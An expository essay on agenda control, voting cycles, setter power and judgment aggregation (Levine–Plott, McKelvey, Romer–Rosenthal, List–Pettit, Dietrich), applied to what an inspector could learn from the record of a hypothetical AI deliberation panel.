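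The most practical answer came from Frederick Frey, whose comment on Wolfinger appeared in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*. Frey proposed looking for a non-issue where some people get far less than others of something they openly value, yet don't try to change this. This test narrows Polsby's infinity of non-issues to a manageable list. It would include air pollution in a town where residents value their health but don't protest, and would normally exclude an unbuilt opera house. Frey also thought the two sides were closer than they sounded. In a passage quoted by Baldwin, he pointed out that Dahl's own book was full of insights into "nonissues, political myths, dominant values" and the rules of the game.

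Frey's rule and Crenson's comparison largely answer the objection that there are too many non-events to study. They also make claims falsifiable. Crenson's claim would have failed if Gary's air had been clean or if no comparable town had acted. Wolfinger's charge still holds against the loose 1970 definition, under which almost any outcome could qualify.

Neither Frey's rule nor Crenson's comparison transfers easily to the proposal for AI deliberation. Frey's rule depends on people openly valuing something, so it misses animals, future generations and anyone whose wants have been shaped by power, as Lukes feared. Crenson's method needs a comparable case, as East Chicago was for Gary. An inspector could ask why one national panel on space resources never discussed who should decide when a dozen similar panels had, but a single deliberation on behalf of all humanity would have no comparable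 case.

### Bills that never reach a vote

Legislatures seem to offer the cleanest data on agenda control. In the US House of Representatives, the majority party's leaders and committee chairs largely determine which bills reach the floor, and the House publishes how each member voted in recorded votes. Since the 1990s, Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins have argued that the majority uses this control to keep any bill that most of its members oppose off the floor.

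The main measure is the roll rate. A party is "rolled" when a majority of its members vote against a bill and it passes anyway, and its roll rate is the share of passed bills, or of bills voted on, where this happens. House majority parties have very low roll rates and minority parties have much higher ones, as we would expect if the majority effectively controlled which bills reach a vote.

A low roll rate can also arise without a gate. In a hypothetical House, members hold positions on a left-right scale from 0 to 100. The middle member is at 55 in the whole House, 65 in the majority party and 25 in the minority. Every bill would replace an existing law with a policy at 55, and all members vote for whichever is closer to their own position. Most of the majority party then opposes a bill only if the existing law lies between 55 and 75, because those laws are closer to 65 than the bill is.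 Most of the minority opposes a bill if the existing law lies between 0 and 55.

If 100 existing laws, spread evenly along the scale, all come up for a vote, the majority is rolled on 20 bills and the minority on 55. The majority does better even though its leaders have blocked nothing, because the middle of the House is closer to the middle of the larger party.

When the majority's leaders control the agenda, they hold back the 20 bills that would roll their party. The other 80 pass, so the majority's recorded roll rate falls to zero and the minority's rises to 55 out of 80, or 69 per cent.

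But a third House, also without a gate, can leave nearly the same record as the House with one. On the pivot theory of Keith Krehbiel, David Brady and Craig Volden, laws near the centre survive because a large minority of senators can filibuster a change or the president can veto it. Suppose this protects every law between 40 and 80, and the House does not take up bills that would fail elsewhere. Of the 60 bills that come up, the majority is rolled on none and the minority on 40, or 67 per cent. A researcher with the voting record would see roll rates of 0 and 67 per cent in this House and 0 and 69 per cent in the House with a gate, although leaders suppressed 20 bills in the House with a gate and none in this one.

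A raw roll rate therefore means little until it is compared with the rate expected without agenda control. Krehbiel (2007), in *Partisan Roll Rates in a Nonpartisan Legislature*, built such a baseline with a model in which votes depend only on members' own preferences and chance, not party. Data from the House were consistent with this model. Krehbiel concluded that roll rates overstate the influence of parties and exaggerate the majority's influence compared with the minority's. Leaders may still control the agenda, since data that fit this model may also fit one that includes agenda control.

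High roll rates are easier to interpret, because each roll is a bill that got past the leaders against the wishes of most of their party. Shor and Kistner found that in Texas, where Republicans have held both chambers for more than two decades, about one floor vote in 20 has passed a measure that most Republicans opposed. *Minority Party Capacity in Congress* cites findings that House majorities often cannot control the floor agenda. Leaders' failures to block bills appear in the record, but if they block every bill that most of their party opposes, the record looks much like one from a chamber where they block nothing.

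Elections partly solve this problem. When the House majority changes, many members keep their seats while the people who set the agenda change, so a researcher can compare what the same members voted on, and how often they lost, before and after. The comparison is imperfect because the same election may also have brought in a new president and a different set of problems.

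## Which options are offered and in what order

Researchers who study Congress have to infer what its leaders kept from a vote. Michael Levine, a lawyer, and Charles Plott, an economist, had an easier task in *Agenda Influence and Its Implications* (1977), because they had written the agenda themselves. Their large flying club had to choose its aircraft, and they arranged the questions so that members would choose the planes the two men wanted.

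### The flying club

*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes a club that was to meet once and choose the size and make-up of its fleet by majority vote. Preliminary discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members held strong, conflicting opinions about those that remained. Three hundred fleets make 44,850 pairs, too many to compare in one meeting, so somebody had to break the decision into parts.

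Levine and Plott broke the club's choice of an aircraft fleet into five questions, including the main type of aircraft, the size of the fleet and the number of secondary planes. Each answer eliminated the fleets that did not fit it. The members split 14 to 6 on one question. On another, 13 voted for two secondary planes, and one vote was a 10 to 10 tie. The club's chairman made motions that would have departed from the agenda, but they were out of order.

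The club did not buy its Condorcet winner, the fleet that would have beaten every other fleet in one-to-one majority votes. Members never voted between that fleet and the one they chose, so the vote tally could not have revealed this. To detect it, Levine and Plott needed to know how members ranked the fleets.

A simplified, invented version shows how a majority vote can eliminate an option that most members prefer to the final result. Suppose 21 members choose between a fleet of small planes, a fleet of large planes and a mixed fleet. Eight want small planes and like large ones least, eight have the opposite ranking, and five want a mixed fleet. The mixed fleet is everyone else's second choice, so it would beat either of the others by 13 votes to 8. But if the first question is "Should all our planes be the same size?", the 16 members whose favourite is a uniform fleet vote yes, which eliminates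 the mixed fleet. If three of the remaining five prefer small planes to large ones, small planes win the next vote by 11 to 10.

If the members had compared fleets two at a time, the mixed fleet would have won in any order. A Condorcet winner on the list always survives a series of one-to-one votes if people vote for the option they prefer. It can lose when a question eliminates several options at once, because people then have to judge groups by some rule of thumb. Levine and Plott allowed for three such rules: voting for the group with one's favourite, voting against the group with one's least favourite, and comparing the average appeal of the two groups.

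### Four agendas in the laboratory

The flying club was a single uncontrolled case, and the members might have picked the same fleet under a different agenda. Levine and Plott therefore ran a laboratory version in which 21 people chose one of five options by majority vote. The experimenters set in advance how much each person would receive if each option won, so they knew how everyone ranked the five.

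Researchers wrote four agendas, each designed to lead a group to choose a particular option, and three of them worked. The fourth failed after the group held a straw vote, an informal poll that showed members what the others wanted.

The aircraft example suggests why a straw vote could have this effect. If the eight members who want large planes learn that a uniform fleet will mean small planes, they have a reason to vote for a mixed fleet at the first question. Together with the five who already want a mixed fleet, they have 13 votes, and the agenda fails. Members need to know both how the others will vote and which questions come next.

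Three successes out of four is weak evidence. Levine and Plott wrote cautiously in 1978 that controlling a decision through the agenda alone appeared possible "within a range of circumstances", and that nobody yet knew the limits of that range.

### When majorities go in circles

Unlike the group in the aircraft example, some groups have no option that could beat all the others. In another invented case, three delegates discuss whether to reserve a share of space resources for later generations, delay any large-scale use of them, or adopt rules that lapse after 20 years.

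| Delegate | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reserve | Delay | Lapse |
| B | Delay | Lapse | Reserve |
| C | Lapse | Reserve | Delay |

Reserving beats delaying by two votes to one, with the votes of A and C. Delaying beats the lapsing rules with the votes of A and B, and the lapsing rules beat reserving with the votes of B and C. Each delegate ranks the options consistently, but the group's majorities form a cycle.

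Suppose the chair puts two options to a vote and then sets the winner against the third. If the first vote is between reserving and delaying, reserving wins and then loses to the lapsing rules. The other orders work the same way, so the option that enters last always wins. A chair who knows the rankings can therefore pick any of the three results, and the record will contain two correctly counted votes in each case.

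Cycles arise only from particular combinations of rankings. If three people rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations make a cycle, or one in 18. The chance rises with the number of options, but real people do not rank at random. The political scientist William Riker argued that cycles undermine the idea of a popular will, and Gerry Mackie replied that they are rare in practice. Ingham (2013) thought Mackie had greatly overstated the case against Riker, and found neither good theory nor solid evidence for the hope that deliberation gets rid of cycles.

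Some questions cannot produce a cycle. If the options lie on a single scale, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their own ideal, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. The invented space panel, choosing between 10, 30 and 50 per cent, probably had preferences of this type. If so, changing the order of one-to-one votes could not have steered it, but the council did so by leaving options off the list.

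When a policy has two or more dimensions, such as the share to reserve and the number of years before the rules lapse, cycles are almost unavoidable. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) represents each policy as a point and assumes that each voter prefers whichever policy is closer to their ideal point. Usually every policy loses to some other, because a policy is unbeaten only if the voters' ideal points balance exactly around it. McKelvey proved that when no policy is unbeaten, a finite series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, with each policy beating the one before it. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the result to preferences that do not depend simply on distance.

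A chair who knows everyone's preferences can lead the voters from any starting policy to any other, if voters always choose the option they prefer from each pair offered. Every voter can end up liking the final policy less than the starting one. Something similar can happen when three blocs divide 99 units of a resource and each cares only about its own share.

| Stage | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C | Blocs in favour |
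|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33 | 33 | 33 | |
| First vote | 49 | 0 | 50 | A and C |
| Second vote | 0 | 1 | 98 | B and C |
| Third vote | 2 | 2 | 0 | A and B |

A chair from bloc C would stop after the second vote. A chair who continued to the third would leave all three blocs far worse off than at the start, even though a majority approved each change.

### What limits the chair

McKelvey's theorem concerns what a chair could do under favourable conditions. McKelvey recognised most of its limitations, and Feld, Grofman and Miller examined them in detail in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (1989). The chair has to know what everyone wants, and voters have to act on tiny differences, as bloc B did when it sided with C in the second vote to gain a single unit. The chair also has to choose when the existing policy enters the voting. Normal parliamentary procedure in Britain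 and America brings it in last, so the final policy has to beat it directly. In the example with three blocs, the existing policy is the equal split, which would then beat either of the last two proposals.

Another limit is the number of votes required. Feld and colleagues measured this with the yolk, a circle that marks the rough centre of opinion. A median line is one with no more than half the voters' ideal points on either side, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches all such lines. If it has radius r, and the existing policy is at distance d from its centre, a chair with k votes to hold cannot get a result further out than

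d + 2kr

If the yolk's radius r is 1, a chair who starts at the centre needs at least ten votes to reach a policy 20 units away. A chair can reach any point closer to the centre than the existing policy in at most two votes. Feld and colleagues expected the yolk to be small compared with the spread of opinion in most groups, particularly large ones. An AI panel with thousands of agents would have this protection against being led far from the centre if the agents' views varied widely. If the agents were copies of three personas in equal numbers, the yolk would be about as big as it is for a committee of three.

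Voters can also look ahead. Suppose the delegates know each other's rankings, and the chair puts reserving against delaying first and the lapsing rules last. Delegate A can see that reserving would then lose to the lapsing rules, A's worst outcome, while delaying would beat them. So A votes for delaying, A's second choice, over reserving, A's first. This is strategic voting, and it defeats the chair's plan. But a chair who expects it can put reserving last instead, and delegates who look ahead will then choose the lapsing rules.

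Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 how much foresight protects a group in general. If the chair must announce the whole agenda beforehand and everyone votes strategically, the result cannot be a policy that the existing policy "covers". Policy A covers policy B if a majority prefers A to B and every policy that beats A also beats B. This protection can be considerable, and for some years it seemed to counter McKelvey's more alarming conclusion.

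The outcome a chair can get may depend on whether the agenda is announced in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a chair who decides each proposal after seeing the last vote. In its example, Z is the existing policy, and the chair likes W best, then X, then Y, then Z. From best to worst, the first voter ranks the policies Z, W, X, Y; the second ranks them X, Y, Z, W; and the third ranks them Y, Z, W, X. If the agenda is announced beforehand, the best the chair can get from strategic voters is X. If there are three rounds and the chair can adapt after each vote, the result is W, even though all three voters prefer Z to W.

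The voters reason backwards from the last round. They know from the start that the chair will then propose the policy the chair likes best among those that can beat the current one. That is Y if the current policy is Z, X if it is Y, and W if it is X. In the first round the chair proposes Y. If the voters accept it, two more rounds will take them to X and then W. If they refuse, two more rounds will take them from Z to Y and then X. The first and third voters prefer W to X, so they accept. All three prefer Z to W, but they cannot bind themselves to reject every later proposal.

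Ali and colleagues proved that, given enough rounds, the chair always gets their preferred policy if for every other policy there is one that both the chair and a majority like better. This condition holds when a group is dividing money, and almost always when a policy has three or more dimensions. A chair with a simpler question therefore gains by attaching other issues to it, even settled ones. The chair also needs a deadline, because earlier studies found that the chair's power shrinks greatly if voters can reopen the matter indefinitely. An AI system that moderates a debate and writes each question after reading the previous answers would be in the position of such a chair.

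Strategic voting also protects a group less when the agenda is more complicated than a series of one-to-one contests. Peter Ordeshook and Thomas Schwartz pointed out in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) that most earlier theory assumed such contests, in which each vote removes one option, but that Congress often uses other kinds of agenda. They found that agendas had more influence, even with strategic voters, once they allowed for everything that ordinary parliamentary practice permits. They also proved theorems about the limits of that influence. The flying club's agenda was not a series of one-to-one contests either, because its questions eliminated whole groups of fleets.

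Another limit is that legislatures are far less erratic than they should be if majorities can cycle endlessly. In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979), Shepsle considered what happens if members vote on one dimension at a time. The delegates might vote on the share to reserve and then, separately, on how long the rules last. The middle position wins each vote, and a proposal that trades share against duration never comes to a vote. The result is stable, but it depends on how somebody divided the subject into dimensions. Separate votes could produce a large permanent reserve, even if most members would accept a large reserve only as a temporary measure.

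### Take it or leave it

A chair can influence the outcome without cycles or a long series of votes if voters must accept one proposal or live with the consequences of refusing. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed this situation, with public budgets as their example, in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. Their agenda setter is typically someone like a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that education needs more money and proposes the largest budget that will pass. If voters reject it, the budget falls back to a level fixed by law.

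The largest budget that will pass is easy to derive if preferences are symmetric. Suppose the median voter, with half the electorate on either side, would ideally spend m, and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The fallback is q, which is below m. Rejecting the proposal costs this voter a shortfall of m − q. Accepting a proposal x above m costs an excess of x − m. The voter accepts if the excess is no greater than the shortfall:

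x − m ≤ m − q

x ≤ 2m − q

If the median voter wants a budget of 100 and the budget will be 40 if the proposal fails, that voter accepts any proposal from 40 to 160. Everyone who wants to spend more than the median voter accepts it too, so it passes. If the fallback budget is 80, the highest budget that can pass is 120, and if it is 100 or more, the agenda setter cannot get any increase.

The worse the fallback, the more the setter can extract. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that many voters may therefore be better off if the setter can impose some tax without asking them, a result they called seemingly perverse. With a fallback of zero, the median voter in the example would have to accept a budget of 200. If the school board could raise 80 without a vote, the most it could get approved would be 120, much closer to what the voter wanted.

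An inspector can learn little about this from the vote. When voters approve 160 against a fallback of 40, the result shows only that the median voter would ideally spend at least 100, the midpoint of the two. The count would look much the same whether that ideal was 100 or 160. An inspector therefore needs to know the fallback as well as the result. If the council had asked the space panel to choose between a 60 per cent reserve and no reserve, a panel whose median member wanted 30 per cent could have approved 60, and the log would show a majority in favour.

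Oregon offered a good test. Its school districts had to hold a referendum on any budget above a limit, and that limit was the fallback if voters rejected the budget. The limit was the district's 1916 spending, increased by 6 per cent for each year since. It varied widely between districts, and sitting school boards had no control over it. In many districts it was too low to run the schools.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed the budgets that 111 of these districts put to their voters in 1971. They estimated that a fallback below about $211 per pupil amounted to a threat to close the schools. The threat was real, because failed votes had closed some districts' schools for several months. Districts with fallbacks just below that point proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher than districts just above it, after allowing for differences in income, the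 local tax price and the number of pupils per family. The standard error implies a range from roughly 4 to 25 per cent, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

Voters also behaved as if they were almost entirely unaware of state aid, which averaged about $229 per pupil. They therefore thought the fallback was lower than it was, which strengthened the setter's position.

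Other results fitted the theory less well. A setter who knew exactly what voters would accept would win every referendum narrowly, but only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget on the first vote. Another 25 needed two votes, 13 needed three, and 4 needed four. Romer and Rosenthal's model also predicted that setters would start high and come down after each defeat. But of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 proposed the same budget again, three raised it, and only ten cut it by more than 2 per cent. Ladha and colleagues thought the prospect of closed schools might bring more supporters to the polls the second time, which would give a setter little reason to compromise.

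Districts with a low limit had spent little in 1916, and they may have differed from the others in ways the statistics missed. A later change in the law helps with this problem. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending in cash terms if a vote failed. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited the setter's ability to use the fallback as a threat. The model predicts this, since a fallback close to what voters want leaves the setter almost no room to get higher spending approved.

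The ceiling of 2m − q also depends on voters knowing what they are voting on. Lupia (1992) identified conditions in which any uncertainty among voters removes the ceiling. The setter can then propose its preferred policy, and voters must choose between that and the status quo, even if neither is close to what the median voter wants.

### Procedures that participants find fair

People who have been steered in these ways may not object. In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob (2017) designed a procedure to lead a group of ten to an option an organiser had chosen. The organiser knew something about the members' preferences but could not remove any of the 15 options, bribe anyone or dictate the result. The organiser could only divide the group into two subcommittees, choose their members and chairs, assign the options each would consider, and set the default in case a subcommittee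 could not agree. Each subcommittee picked one option by majority vote, and the whole group then chose between the two.

An invented group of nine shows how this can work. Five members like option U best, then T, then V. The other four like V best, then T, then U. U is the Condorcet winner, beating each of the others by five votes to four, but the organiser wants T. The first subcommittee considers U and V, and recommends V because three of its four members support it. The second considers T and an option nobody likes, and recommends T. In the final vote, which is open to all nine members, T beats V by five to four. Every member voted honestly.

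In Plott and Merlob's experiments, the group tended to choose the organiser's target, and the participants thought the procedure was fair. The researchers had wanted a process that people would see as fair, even though the same people might strongly reject it if they knew its purpose. They noted that keeping the group unaware of that purpose might be essential to success. Even an accurate record of participants' approval is therefore poor evidence that nobody steered them.

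Open voting does not necessarily help either. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had committees of three vote on three proposals in turn. Each proposal gave one member six points and took two points from each of the others. Selfish members would reject all three whatever the order, because a majority loses on each. In practice, members often supported an early proposal, hoping its beneficiary would support theirs later. Early proposals therefore had the advantage, and chairs who could set the order usually put their own first.

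Chairs gained most from this when everyone could see how each member had voted, because they could then tell who deserved a reward. Members whose proposals came late voted against the chair's proposal more often, but mostly when the ballot was secret, and not often enough to deter the chairs. Passing all three proposals left everyone two points better off, so the chairs' use of the order was not simply a loss for the others. The experiment still counts against the idea that a full record of votes protects a group from whoever sets its agenda, because the record was part of what let the chairs benefit from controlling the agenda.

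### Is there a neutral agenda?

Levine and Plott doubted whether "manipulation" was the right word for what they had done. An agenda can distort a group's preference only if the group has one independently of the agenda. The members have preferences, but the group may have none that exists independently of which questions the members are asked and in what order.

In the clearest case, that of the three delegates, two would object to any result, and would be right that a majority preferred another option. No voting order shows what the group "really" wants, so no order can misrepresent it. The chair could draw the order by lot to give each option an equal chance and remove any suspicion of favouritism, but the result would then depend on the draw.

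The doubt has less force in the flying club, where the agenda kept the mixed fleet from winning even though it was the Condorcet winner. That gives a fairly natural standard for measuring the distortion, but somebody still has to choose the standard. In the example with 21 members, the mixed fleet beat each rival by 13 to 8, yet it would have come last, with five votes, if everyone had named a favourite. Someone who thinks first choices matter most could say that the question about uniform fleets served the members well.

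A Condorcet winner also depends on which options are listed. If 30 per cent beats 10 and 50, it wins among those three, but a 50 per cent reserve that lapses after 20 years might beat it. Nobody can list every conceivable option, as the flying club found with a few hundred, so somebody has to shorten the list and decide how to compare the options that remain. Every method of doing this favours some options over others. When the questions are logically connected, their order can also matter because an early answer may commit the group to a later one.

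This does not make all agendas equally good. Some results hold under any sensible order, while others depend on an order the chair picked to suit a private aim. Levine and Plott question whether the group's choice was distorted, but that doubt does not excuse a chair who conceals the aim. Members who knew of it could vote differently, as the people in the laboratory did after their straw vote, and might insist on adding options of their own.

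An inspector can test whether the result depends on the order of voting if the record includes each participant's full ranking of the options. The three delegates could have followed any of three agendas of one-to-one votes, and their rankings show that each leads to a different result, which the chair should have told them. An inspector cannot do this calculation from minutes that contain only the votes, like the flying club's tallies. Rankings also cannot show what would have happened with a longer list of options. For the space panel, the same calculation would give 30 per cent whatever the order of the three percentages.

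## Premises accepted before the reasoning starts

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "All fish can fly, and a trout is a fish, so a trout can fly" is valid but not sound. An inspector who tests whether each step in a deliberation record follows from earlier ones is testing validity, and would accept the trout argument despite its false premise.

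Every conclusion follows validly from some set of premises, so whoever chooses the premises has great influence over the result. A group takes some premises as given before it starts and accepts others by vote along the way. It can accept every premise by an honest majority and still reach a conclusion that most of its members reject, so a recorded majority for each premise is less of a safeguard than it looks.

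### Three judges and a contract

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses one of Kornhauser and Sager's cases, in which three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant's behaviour breached it (Q).

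| | Valid contract (P) | Breach (Q) | Liable (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, yet a majority accepts P, a majority accepts Q, and a majority rejects "P and Q". The defendant loses if the court votes on the two premises and deduces the verdict, but wins if it votes on the verdict directly. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. It arises because only Judge 3 belongs to both the majority for P and the majority for Q.

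Suppose three judges each decide every premise by tossing a coin. With two premises, most judges reject the conclusion in 6 of the 16 cases where both premises win a majority. With three premises, they reject it in 42 of the 64 cases where all three win a majority. Real judges' opinions tend to be correlated, which should make the paradox rarer, but a long argument has many more than three premises.

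In List and Pettit's second example, the employees of a company they own consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees doubts a different claim, so all three claims pass by two votes to one, although every employee thinks the group should keep the pay rise. If the minutes contain only the votes on the claims and the deduction from them, a reader cannot tell that no employee supported the decision.

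### Settling questions one at a time

Long deliberations usually settle some questions early and build on the answers. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, studies groups that do this by a strict rule. If earlier decisions logically settle a new question, the group accepts the implied answer, whatever its members now think. Otherwise it follows the majority. Courts bound by precedent and governments that want to keep their promises behave somewhat like this.

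Under this rule, the three judges can reach any of three results.

| Order of questions | First vote | Second vote | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liability | Valid contract | Breach | Liable |
| Liability, contract, breach | Not liable | Valid contract | No breach |
| Liability, breach, contract | Not liable | Breach | No valid contract |

Each record would contain two true majority votes and one valid deduction. Once the court has found the defendant not liable, it has to give up one of the premises, and the order of the questions determines which. This path dependence doesn't require the majority cycles that can arise when people rank options.

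List also describes a government of three ministers considering more spending on education, health and defence. Two of the three favour each increase. The ministers all oppose a tax rise, and they agree that the government could afford any two of the increases without one, but not all three. If they rule out a tax rise first and then approve the increases for education and health, they have to refuse the one for defence, which two of them want. If they approve the three increases first, they have to raise taxes, which none of them wants. Someone who cares mainly about defence would therefore put the question of taxes last.

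Participants can also exploit the order. Suppose the ministers vote on taxes first and defence last. The minister who favours both the health and defence increases can vote against the health increase, so that it fails and the defence increase passes. The tally is accurate even though that minister's vote on health was insincere.

A single reasoner can have the same trouble. List imagines someone who finds each of these claims plausible when considering it alone:

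- Young people should be free to decide their own plans after school.
- If they should be free to do so, compulsory national service is not justifiable.
- Compulsory national service reduces crime among the young.
- If it reduces crime, it is justifiable.

A person who starts with the first two claims must conclude that national service is unjustifiable and reject one of the others, while starting with the last two leads to the conclusion that it is justifiable. List proved that different orders can lead to opposite answers exactly when the claims a reasoner is inclined to accept cannot all be true together. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) applies the same model to framing effects, where describing a choice differently may lead people to consider the background claims in a different order.

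An individual can in principle fix the problem by finding the contradiction and removing it. This doesn't work for the judges because each judge's views are consistent, and the contradiction appears only when the court combines them.

### Why changing the voting rule does not solve the problem

List and Pettit proved that majority voting is not the only procedure with this defect. They consider any procedure that turns the members' judgements into a single set of judgements for the group, where the propositions include at least P, Q, "P and Q" and the denial of "P and Q". They set three conditions:

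- **Universal domain.** The procedure works for every combination of views that members could hold, as long as each member's own views are rational.
- **Anonymity.** It gives no member's views special weight.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgement on each proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

The group's judgements must also be rational, meaning that the group accepts each proposition or its denial, but never both, and accepts everything that follows from what it has accepted. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can meet all these requirements in a group of two or more.

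The court example shows why this holds for a group of three. Two judges support each of the claims "there was a valid contract", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable". Anonymity and systematicity together require the procedure to treat all three claims alike. If it accepts them all, the court contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, the court has to accept that there was no valid contract and no breach but that the defendant is liable, which is also a contradiction.

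A group can avoid contradicting itself by dropping one of the requirements. It could let one member decide, which breaks anonymity. It could also require more than a simple majority, but this would leave some questions open. With k propositions, the group will always be consistent if it accepts only those supported by more than (k − 1)/k of its members. The court has three propositions, so each would need the support of more than two-thirds of the judges, which means all three, and the court would reach no verdict.

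The problem does not arise if the members can be ordered from left to right so that, on every proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. Majority voting then gives an odd-numbered group the views of its middle member. List and Pettit mention the hope that discussion might bring a group closer to this pattern, but nobody can guarantee that it will.

The most natural way to avoid List and Pettit's impossibility result is to vote only on the premises and deduce the rest, which breaks systematicity. But the group first has to agree on which propositions are the premises. Someone who is sure that the employees should keep their pay rise may take that as a premise and infer that the danger is not serious or the guard does not work. List and Pettit find no independent way to identify which propositions a group should treat as premises. Someone has to choose them,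 and may do so before the record begins.

As with rankings of options, an inspector can detect path dependence if the record contains every participant's view on every proposition, including those the group settled by deduction. The organisers of an AI panel could easily collect these views by asking each agent about every listed proposition before the debate and again before the votes.

### Changing which propositions come up

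The judges and ministers considered the same propositions, whatever the order. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, describes a chair who can replace the propositions. In the paper's example, the three board members of a central bank are due to vote on whether prices will rise. The chair wants them to conclude that prices will rise but knows that two of them disagree, so the chair replaces that question with two others.

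| Proposition | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices will rise (removed) | Yes | No | No | No |
| The economy will grow | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| If it grows, prices will rise | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Both new propositions pass, and together they entail that prices will rise. An inspector who sees only the votes and the deduction would find nothing wrong.

Dietrich asks which voting rules protect a group against a chair who can change the agenda, assuming the members' opinions stay the same. He defines three degrees of protection. Under basic protection, the chair cannot reverse the group's judgement on any proposition that is on both the old and new agendas. Full protection extends this to judgements that the group's other answers imply. The court lacks full protection, because voting on contract and breach implies that the defendant is liable, while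 voting on liability alone gives the opposite answer. Focal protection covers only judgements that all the members share, whether or not they vote on them directly. The employees lack even that, since voting on three premises overturned their unanimous view about the pay rise.

Basic protection requires the group's judgement on each proposition to depend only on what members think of that proposition. If the voting rule also respects unanimous agreement, focal protection requires the group's whole set of judgements to match some member's set, though not always the same member's. When an agenda contains more than one issue, a rule gives full protection only if it always adopts a particular member's views or gives the same answers whatever anyone thinks.

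A rule that gives both basic and focal protection and respects complete agreement must be a dictatorship, unless the agenda has no more than two issues or is what Dietrich calls nested. A nested agenda is a chain of propositions in which each implies the next, such as "prices will rise by at most 2 per cent", "by at most 3 per cent" and so on. Majority voting works on a nested agenda because it gives the group the judgements of its median member.

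The invented panel on space resources could have had a nested agenda, with votes on whether the reserve should be at least 10, at least 30 and at least 50 per cent. But by Dietrich's theorem, the exception holds only if the council can't add anything else to the agenda. If it could add "animals have a claim on the reserve", the agenda would no longer be a chain, and no rule that gives every agent a say could guarantee both protections. So a group that wants to share power among its members can't rely on the voting rule alone and has to limit what its agenda setter can do.

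### Where moral reflection starts

In these examples the members' opinions are fixed and only the questions change. But people reflect on morality partly to change their opinions. Most moral philosophers do this using reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Knight's *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry, *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes it as adjusting principles and judgements to each other in the light of relevant argument and theory.

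Reflective equilibrium starts with considered judgements, the moral views people form when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain. Someone might believe that torturing a dog wrongs the dog, and also find it plausible that only beings who can make agreements have moral claims. Dogs cannot make agreements, so the person has to revise one of these views. In the wide version of the method, which Rawls favoured, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Ideally they would consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this, so in practice people work from a shorter list.

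Two people who follow the method carefully can reach different conclusions. One may give up the principle about agreements, while the other keeps it and decides that torturing the dog is wrong because it coarsens the torturer. Both end up with coherent views. Rawls accepted that the judgements people start with, and the "course of reflection itself", may affect which principles they settle on.

The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made this point in 2010 with the extreme case of someone who confidently judges, from the start, that killing people at random is morally required. Rawls's conditions restrict the circumstances in which people form considered judgements, not the content of those judgements, so this one is admissible. The person could then find principles that fit it and reach equilibrium while following every rule of the method. If the resulting view is unreasonable,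 following the method properly is not enough to justify a conclusion, and the starting judgements must pass some further test.

T. M. Scanlon replies that the justification comes from the process, in which people learn more about their judgements and may change them as they look for principles to explain them. On this view, the random killer would have to face all the arguments against the judgement, and it would probably not survive. Knight adds that anyone who filtered out bad judgements in advance would need moral criteria, and might choose criteria they would reject after reflection. Knight's example is a person with far-right convictions who also feels a faint attachment to equality and liberty. A filter that admitted only confident judgements would remove the ones most likely to change this person's mind.

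Other defenders expect less of reflective equilibrium. Kenneth Walden's *In defense of reflective equilibrium* (2013) argues that the critics have misunderstood the method. Knight cites Walden as saying that the method is what remains once people accept that nobody can set criteria of success before thinking the subject through. Knight also compares a person who never gives up random killing with a scientist who never gives up creationism. The scientist's findings may be unreasonable even though he appears to follow scientific procedure.

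These replies give good reasons to keep using the method, but they do not make a record of conscientious reflection evidence for its conclusion. Scanlon himself holds that accepting that somebody searched conscientiously does not commit anyone else to thinking the resulting principles justified. He recommends finding where two people's reflections diverged and asking which of them made the better decision there, which requires a second reflection to compare with the first. His reply to Kelly and McGrath also depends on the person meeting the arguments that would dislodge a bad starting judgement, but in an AI panel the council may decide which arguments the agents meet.

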